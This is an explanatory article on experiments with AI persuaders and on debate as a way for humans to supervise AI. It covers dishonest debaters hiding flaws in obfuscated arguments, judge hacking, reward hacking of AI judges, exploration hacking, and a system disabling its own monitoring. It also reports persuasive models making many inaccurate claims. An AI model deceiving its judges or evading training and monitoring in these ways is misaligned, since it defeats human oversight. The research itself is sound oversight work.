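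Nobody argued for the other side in these conversations, so they were not full debates. The participant could object, but had not prepared and had no reason to defend a position for long. This is closer to consultancy, where a single advocate addresses the judge. Competitive debaters train to find the weak point in a rival's case, but here they had no rival, so the results don't show how a champion would do against the same AI models in front of an audience that heard both.

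### Coaching the debaters and slowing the machine

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the participant, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place.

The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, too little to distinguish from chance. In a comparison of the debaters with the AI models used in the same experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

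Slowing the AI and shortening its messages had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Over six replies, the AI would write about 1,760 words and a debater about 320. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

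Language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length requested on day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far and $p_t$ is the share of the planned sample already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, the new target would be (51 − 30.5) / 0.5, or 41 words. The method matches average length over the whole experiment, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

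Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limits lowered the AI's result by 4.2 points. Coaching had barely changed the debaters' results, so it probably had little to do with the tie.

A text debate without limits on time or length favours a machine over a person, even a champion who has prepared for weeks. The experimental software added slightly to the machine's advantage because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff with a file of ready-made answers would be faster. In a spoken debate with equal speaking times, such as the one in 2019, a machine can't deliver five times as many words as its opponent. But speech may also affect other things, such as rapport, and the experiments did not test spoken debate.

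The researchers imposed the limits on speed and length together, so they can't say which mattered more. They think the main cause of the AI's advantage is the amount of information it can fit into a conversation. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7. The groups and AI conditions that made more claims were also more persuasive.

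However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. At equal length, the debaters' persuasiveness evidently depended partly on something other than the number of facts they stated.

### Donations, and what remained months later

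Participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

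Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence, hence the claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the 10.8 pence difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 12.8 pence. The difference is well established, but only for this setting, where canvassers who normally talk to people were typing to strangers, and participants were giving pennies from a survey bonus rather than committing to a monthly direct debit.

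The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically between 4.5 and 10 months after their conversations. The shifts in opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, remained after one month. A vote taken at the end of a debate measures people's opinions when the speakers' influence is near its strongest, so it poorly predicts what they will think months later.

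### More persuasive and less accurate

None of these shifts shows that the persuader was right. In the 2025 study, researchers instructed the models to argue for liberal or conservative positions, and the models could move people towards either. However, researchers can check the models' factual claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations. A language model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample, the model's scores agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. By this lenient threshold, 81% of the claims were accurate.

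The share was lower in many of the most persuasive conditions. The table shows, in percentage points, what happened when the researchers changed a model's instructions or training, or compared two versions of it.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing models to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3, averaged across the studies | −16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
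| Using that version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Generating several replies and sending the one that another model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 for open models | −2.2 |
| Training open models on conversations that had persuaded people | No clear effect | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use invented information | No clear effect | −2.5 |

The first row shows that the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. It made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. A model that has to produce so many claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

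The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, even though an invented statistic can fit an argument better than a real one. In the last row, telling a model to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the researchers found no sign that false claims added to persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of producing a lot of information. If so, developers might be able to remove many of them without losing much persuasiveness, and the fourth row is modest evidence that accuracy can improve without such a loss.

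### Is it fair to win by supplying more information?

This is encouraging for defenders of the machines. People are supposed to change their minds when they learn relevant facts, and a speaker does nothing wrong by supplying more of them than the other side. A machine that wins this way is more like a well-prepared expert than a demagogue. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate the information is. They add that it should be compared with the advocacy it would replace, which is often selective or misleading too.

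In the 2025 figures, a model in an average condition made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 4.7 accurate claims and 0.9 inaccurate ones. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, it made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones. Listeners in those conditions therefore heard roughly three times as many accurate claims as in an average condition, and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

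That listener is better informed if she can tell the true claims from the false ones, because she has gained ten true claims and can ignore the rest. If she believes everything, she now holds six or seven false beliefs about the subject instead of one. The defence works much better for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Such models may already exist, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. A system's persuasiveness therefore doesn't show whether its facts are accurate, and each model needs to be checked separately.

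Accuracy scores also miss what a persuader leaves out. A model arguing for a higher pension age could pass a fact-check by giving a dozen correct figures about the cost of pensions, yet never mention people whose jobs wear them out by sixty. Human advocates also leave things out, but a listener who has just heard a dozen correct figures may be less likely to suspect an omission.

The listener also has very little time. In the 2026 experiments, 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would mean a new one about every 23 seconds, too fast to look up even a fraction of them. If organisers gave both sides the same number of words and minutes, the machine would lose its advantage in volume and the listener would have fewer claims to check. But a system limited to 50 words can still make a false claim, and the listener may not find out unless somebody who knows the subject has a reason to point it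 out.

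## The theory of debate as a way to supervise AI

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems against opponents that gain by exposing false claims. They were concerned about tasks that people cannot supervise directly. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They may be unable to make a robot do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for people to notice.

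A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might the reply. In a debate, the two systems can keep responding to each other until they reach a point simple enough for a person to judge.

### The 2018 proposal

Two copies of the same model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum, and training adjusts the model to win more often. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. Because human time is scarce, Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the training debates.

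The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater that lies will usually lose to a copy of itself that points out the lie, so training should favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for only some questions and judges.

In an example from the 2018 paper, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full justification would be a tree containing every point and counterpoint. The debate follows one branch of that tree to its end, so the judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures.

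The rules differ from those of the public debates with Project Debater. Nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters may give the same answer. A debater can also win by refuting one of the opponent's points and ignoring the rest, whereas a speaker in a student competition would lose marks for doing so.

Irving and colleagues admitted that training a system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. But unlike the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, a debater faces an opponent. Every false claim gives that opponent a chance to win, if the opponent can find it and the judge can recognise it as false. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but the debaters could then agree on a consistent lie and share the reward.

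### A dispute over 1,024 records

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its 1,024 patient records mention a certain side effect. The correct answer is 290, but Alice says 300, and the judge has time to read only one record. The method Irving and colleagues describe for debating how many primes are in a range also works here.

In the first round, Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the archive. She says 150 and 150, and the judge confirms that these add up to 300. Bob knows that the second half contains 140, so he disputes that half. In the second round, Alice divides its 150 between two blocks of 256 records. She says 80 and 70, but the true numbers are 74 and 66, so Bob can dispute either.

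Each round halves the disputed part, from 1,024 records to 512 and so on down to one. Alice can shift her surplus from one half to the other but cannot get rid of it, because her figures must add up to the number she gave before. After ten rounds, she has committed to the claim that one specific record mentions the side effect. The judge reads that record and finds that it doesn't.

If Alice had said 290, she could have given the true count in every round, and Bob would have had no false figure to dispute. Her best strategy is therefore to give the correct total at the start. The judge's work also grows much more slowly than the archive. A dispute over about a billion records would take thirty rounds, and the judge would still read only one record.

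The method requires more of the other participants. Bob must know the correct count for every block, or he can't tell which half to dispute. The judge must be able to see the real record, or they will have only the debaters' conflicting claims. The question must also break down into parts that the judge knows how to recombine. This is easy when the judge only has to add the parts, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it would work for evidence that people weigh less formally.

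### What a judge limited to quick checks could settle

The general result behind this example comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, $H$, that must run quickly, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can answer only questions that are quick to solve, a class called P. If one AI system gives it a proposed solution, $H$ can answer questions in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find, as with a large sudoku.

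Two opposing debaters extend its reach much further. The program accepts a claim $q$ under perfect play if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has a further statement $x_2$, and so on until the program accepts her claim. If the length of the debate can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, this game can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it would need an extremely long time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

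One PSPACE problem is to decide which side wins a board game with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly. Nobody can examine every possible game of Go, but two perfect players could show which side wins by playing once, and a beginner could count the final score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that debate with cross-examination corresponds to an even more complex class, NEXP, where just checking a solution can take exponential time.

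The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computation this takes, that the question is precise, and that the judge never misapplies the rules. It does not show that training can produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues feared, for example, that training might cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters were honest, they would get no practice in exposing lies and might forget how, and a debater that started lying again would then win for a while.

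Irving and colleagues also found that the halving method fails on questions about processes that involve chance. Suppose Alice describes a simulated year of weather in which it rains every day. Each rainy day is plausible, so a judge who checks only one day-to-day step finds nothing wrong, although a full year of daily rain is extremely unlikely. They left open how to debate such questions.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei called the PSPACE result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to achieve all of it. But the result does show that a weak judge can supervise answers to some questions that are much too hard for the judge to answer alone.

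The paper's one experiment was much simpler than a debate in words. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if its opponent did not have to commit to a wrong digit in advance. Neither program could forge a pixel, so the experiment tested the selective use of evidence, not false statements.

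### A thousand steps and one hidden flaw

Bob won the dispute over the records because he always knew which half was wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes, who was working on debate with Paul Christiano, described what can happen when a debater doesn't know this. In her *obfuscated arguments problem*, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a dishonest debater can efficiently produce an argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute.

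Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step holds, and 999 of them do. All the steps look plausible, and the judge needs a full day to check each one. Bob is as capable as Alice and suspects that the conclusion is false, but he can't tell which step is wrong, and Alice may not know either.

If the judge examines one step at random, the chance of finding the flaw is one in a thousand. For an even chance, the judge would have to examine 500 different steps, which would take 500 days. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because Bob would have to guess in each of ten rounds which half contained the flaw, and the probability of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

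The judge can't reject every long argument in which Bob suspects a flaw, because Bob could say the same about a correct one, and honest debaters with long arguments would lose. But if Bob has to locate the flaw, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments long enough. In such cases lying is easier than refuting the lie, while the 2018 proposal depends on the claim that it is harder.

When a question is too hard for a debater, the honest response is to admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters who do this and show why the question is too hard. But they warned that debate would be useless if debaters could successfully plead ignorance on any question. A judge who accepted that plea whenever an argument ran to a thousand steps would settle few difficult questions.

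The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw at once. Real systems have limited computing power, and making both debaters equally capable doesn't solve the problem, because hiding an error can take much less work than finding it.

### Repairs and what they cost

One way to keep debaters from hiding flaws is to restrict debate to answers they can justify by working through a complete procedure. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras took this approach in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*. One debater carries out the procedure, the other looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from having far more.

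Doubly-efficient debate requires the procedure itself to be short enough to carry out. Suppose a claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of these rests on ten more, and so on for twelve levels. The bottom level then contains a trillion sub-claims. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement even in this case, but that working through the whole tree is usually infeasible.

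Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, examined how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Suppose the procedure has 1,048,576 elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names a step that he says is wrong. Naming it takes 20 bits, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. The judge reads those 20 bits, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, which makes 23 in all:

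$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2(\text{number of steps}) + 3$$

They proved that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, they estimate around 20 queries, though this is best taken as an order of magnitude. If judging the full debate would take as many steps as the cube of the question's length, the formula gives about 63 bits, which is still very few.

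However, Alice would then have to write out $10^{18}$ results. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it shows how to save the judge's time but does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether limited debaters could save the judge as much time, and whether real language models would. Reading a bit is also much simpler than judging whether a study supports a policy.

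*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a more direct response to the problem, called *prover-estimator debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability, so it doesn't have to know exactly which one is false. The method requires a *stable* argument, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims don't change its conclusion.

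The thousand-step argument is not stable, because the verdict depends on small differences in the probability of each step. If each step has a 99.9% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. At 99.99% per step, it is about 90%. An estimator could hardly tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a single step.

Prover-estimator debate also gives a weaker guarantee than the 2018 game, as Li and colleagues explain. It holds on average over many questions, so debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. And it ensures only that each dishonest strategy loses to some reply, which may be different for each strategy, as in rock, paper, scissors, where every throw loses to another but none beats them all. Training is more stable when a single strategy beats all others.

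Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, designed a protocol for the same stable arguments in which an honest debater wins whatever the opponent does. In one example, the debaters Alice and Bob agree to settle a claim by the majority of the published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support her. If the majority is against her, at most 49 papers support her, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because challenging one of the 66 at random gives him about a one-in-four chance of exposing a false statement. Ten independent challenges would all miss only about 5% of the time.

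If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single mistake would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he is right, Alice loses without anyone checking a paper.

Bob's chance of success shrinks with each added level of sub-claims, but far more slowly than the number of sub-claims grows. The table assumes that each claim branches into 99 sub-claims and that Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level.

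| Levels | Sub-claims at the bottom | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 |

With three levels, about 190 repetitions of the debate would expose a false answer 95% of the time.

This protocol rules out sensitive arguments even when they are correct. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so an honest Alice who has a valid thousand-step proof and no sturdier argument would lose. Software can check some proofs step by step, but few arguments outside mathematics are in a form it can check. Li and colleagues defend the restriction for questions that depend on human judgement, saying that people should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and collapses if one is wrong.

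They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to assume more about how people judge, or find a way to exploit the debaters' own limits.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagined a developer using an AI system internally to automate research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They assumed that the system is not extremely superhuman.

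The argument for debate is that it can reward honest answers during training, so a system trained this way will be mostly honest. Some errors will remain, but a few mistakes are acceptable in this setting, and the developer can keep training the system while it is in use. The table groups the main premises and gives a possible way to examine each one.

| Premise | Kind of claim | How to examine it |
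|---|---|---|
| Honest debaters win under the rules, given a reliable judge and stable arguments | Mathematical | Check the proof |
| Real research questions have stable arguments | Empirical | Try to break down many such questions |
| Training brings the debaters close to their best play | Empirical | Look for successful lies on questions with known answers |
| The debaters try out enough strategies during training | Empirical | Search for strategies that they never use |
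| Human judges are accurate enough on the final, simple questions | Empirical | Test them where the answers are known |
| A small number of errors does no serious harm | Empirical | Examine what the system can access and change |

Mathematics therefore supports only one step in the argument. The premise about trying out strategies is especially hard to confirm. Training can reward or punish only what a model does, so a model that avoids certain strategies throughout training may keep an uncorrected tendency. Researchers call this avoidance exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say their argument requires a solution to it.

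The premise about harm depends on what the system can do with a wrong answer. If it completes 10,000 research tasks and 1% of its answers are wrong, 100 errors enter the research, and researchers may catch many of them later. But a single error could be too many if it allowed the system to disable its own monitoring. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat internal research as a low-stakes use only if the surrounding security is good enough.

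### When judges make predictable mistakes

Even a perfect protocol ends with a human judge answering a simple question, and the judge may get it wrong. Irving and colleagues pointed to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a real flaw in an opponent's argument has no effect unless the judge recognises it as a flaw. Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate is useful only if judges have a certain minimum ability.

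Judges do not have to understand everything the debaters discuss. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to a single inference about "functors" and "adjoints". A judge who has never heard these words could still see that the conclusion follows from the premises both debaters accept. But Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

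Systematic errors, which a judge makes repeatedly on the same kind of question, are more dangerous than occasional slips because a debater can learn to exploit them. Suppose the judge in the hospital dispute consistently misreads 1% of the 1,024 records, or about ten. The debaters' choices determine which record the judge reads, and a dishonest debater gains by ending the debate on one of those ten. Misreadings could therefore affect more than the one debate in a hundred expected if the record were chosen at random. The judge's 99% accuracy is then a poor guide to how often the right side wins, because one wrong reading decides the whole question.

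Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win debates that break claims into sub-claims, a problem called *judge hacking*. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, they consider it crucial that judges be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could bring before them. The problem also arises in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task.

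Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed changing the protocol to partly reduce the problem. He wanted to rely only on assumptions about people that are sensible in advance and can be verified by experiment. Wei Dai objected in a comment that experiments cannot verify the assumed rate of human error on the many questions with no known answer.

Voudouris and his co-authors suggested that diverse juries might help. Suppose that three judges each misread 1% of the records, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The probability that at least two of them misread a given record is

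$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

Among 1,024 records, that gives an average of 0.3 that would fool the majority, compared with about ten that would fool a single judge. In roughly three archives out of four, a dishonest debater would have no record that could fool the majority. A billion records, however, would include about 300,000 that could, so larger debates would need larger or better juries.

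The calculation depends on the judges making different mistakes. If all three misread the same ten records, the jury is no better than one judge, and adding more judges of the same kind won't help. Using diverse judges is meant to prevent this, but diversity can be hard to achieve. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the strongest AI judges it tested shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

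Using a jury of several judges can make errors more likely when a misconception is widespread. If each of three independent judges has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 65% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes in 2018 as a remedy for belief bias, but a vote corrects a bias only if most of the judges don't share it.

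## Experiments in which people judge debates between machines

Theorists have worked out what a reliable judge could achieve with ideal debaters, while experimenters test what real people achieve with imperfect ones, using questions whose answers the experimenters already know. In the earliest studies, people also wrote the arguments, standing in for AI systems that might one day write them.

### From written arguments to GPT-4 Turbo

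In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text pick the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments, and readers did about as well with the arguments as without them.

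A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result with a longer exchange. Their judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters and judges came from a pool of 19 people, most of them members of New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. There were only 154 debates and 96 consultancies, so the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The researchers also added consultancies several months after the debates began, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

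When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges of GPT-4's debates averaged −1.20 under the scoring rule described earlier, below the −1 they would have scored by declaring the answers equally likely and stopping at once. GPT-4 rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

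GPT-4 was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Adding an opposing debater helps little if judges can already tell when a consultant is arguing for the wrong answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo and tried to make it more persuasive. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge. The questions were again about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges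 chose the right answer.

| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who read these stories themselves would probably score at least 89%, so the human judges did almost as well as if they had read them. However, the judges were well prepared. The researchers trained 30 people, kept 21, and gave them several weeks of practice before the test. They chose the 21 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without looking at who had the right answers.

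Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about.

They also used AI judges to test what happens as the speakers become more persuasive. In a tournament of 20 debaters, each a language model with some method of improving its speeches, the debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer. This advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters, and judges were more accurate when such debaters faced copies of themselves. Judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because the methods that made the consultants more persuasive helped them most when they were wrong. These results support the central hope behind debate, at least for these stories and for models whose earlier training had inclined them towards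 honesty.

### How much the hidden text explains

Michael, Khan and their colleagues hid the story from the judge, which creates an *information asymmetry*. This lets researchers study supervision without waiting for superhuman AI, but it also makes large gains easier to achieve. A judge who has only the question is close to guessing, so even one genuine sentence from the story may settle the question.

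Khan and colleagues found that debate raised human accuracy by 28 percentage points over answering from the question alone. Consultancy raised it by 18, even though half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer. As a rough estimate, most of the gain came from having someone who had read the story and could quote it, and the opponent added the remaining 10 points.

Hiding the text from judges doesn't guarantee that debate will help them, since the readers in the 2022 experiments hadn't read the whole text either and saw no gain. The debaters also have to choose well what to reveal. Michael and colleagues ran debates between people in which the judge saw only 3.5% of the story on average and was still right 84% of the time.

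The larger problem is that supervisors won't always have software that can confirm a quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out. Much of a language model's knowledge comes from its training and has no single source to quote. A future system might also reason better than its supervisor, and hiding a text from the judge doesn't simulate that advantage. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same information as the debaters in 2024, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judges answer directly.

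### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with relevant sources to cite, argued for and against each claim.

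The questions were also hard for judges who held the mainstream view, who were right only 64% of the time before the debates, hardly more often than the sceptics. For example, one claim stated that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Somebody who firmly believes in masks might reject that claim, although it is true.

Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Rahman and colleagues report that the benefit was greatest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, which is the gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The gap was wide for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points. For sceptics, consultancy raised accuracy by 5 points, and the remaining advantage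 of debate was small enough to be due to chance.

When a single consultant contradicted a judge's correct answer, the judge gave up that answer in 51% of sessions. The rate was 60% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics. People who distrust official advice may also be slower to believe a confident machine, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

The researchers gave climate claims only to AI judges, so the results for people cover only COVID-19. On COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions.

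### Claude Opus 4.5 before 507 people

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with human judges, and the NeurIPS conference accepted their paper for 2026. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no hidden text or quotation tool, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up, so judges had only the two conflicting accounts and what they already knew.

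The debates concerned ten scientific and technical developments, such as exoplanets, nuclear fusion and bioprinting. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues called those who chose the true statement *grounded* and the others *erroneous*. Participants then received a more specific question, which the debate would address, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and then gave up.

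In that debate, one copy of Claude pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The reply is a valid inference from a false premise, and a judge who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which copy to believe.

With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, which could easily be chance. With debate, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. But 57.6% is not much higher than the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 judges, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so on this result alone the judges may have been no better than chance after the debate. They had also started well below chance, which left plenty of room for improvement.

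The group that had a consultant started almost 10 points higher, so comparing the changes is fairer than comparing the final scores. According to a rough calculation from the published counts, the changes differed by 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36 before correction for multiple tests. Debate probably did better than consultancy, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

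In two other conditions of the same study, people judged a debate in the same way before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other. Neither rise was significant after correction. Across all three conditions, 157 of 324 people had the right answer before the debate and 190 did afterwards, a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%. The interval for that gain is about 5 to 16 points, and the final accuracy is clearly above chance. The combined gain of about 10 points is therefore a better estimate of how much these debates improved accuracy than the 16 points in the headline result.

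### Correcting errors or preventing them

The number of people who changed their answers suggests a slightly different account from the paper's title, which says that humans "correct their judgments" through debate. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues published. The Carro counts cover the 92 judges in the main debate condition.

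| Experiment | Format | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Rahman | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Carro | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Carro | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Far fewer people abandoned a right answer after a debate than after hearing from a consultant who was right only half of the time. The two corrected about the same number of people who were wrong. In both experiments, the opponent mainly helped by stopping people from being persuaded of something false.

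This makes sense if listeners tend to believe whoever is talking to them. A consultant then corrects many people when it has the right answer and misleads many when it has the wrong one. In a debate, everyone who is wrong hears the case for the right answer but also a rebuttal of it, so some don't change their minds. People who are right hear their own view defended.

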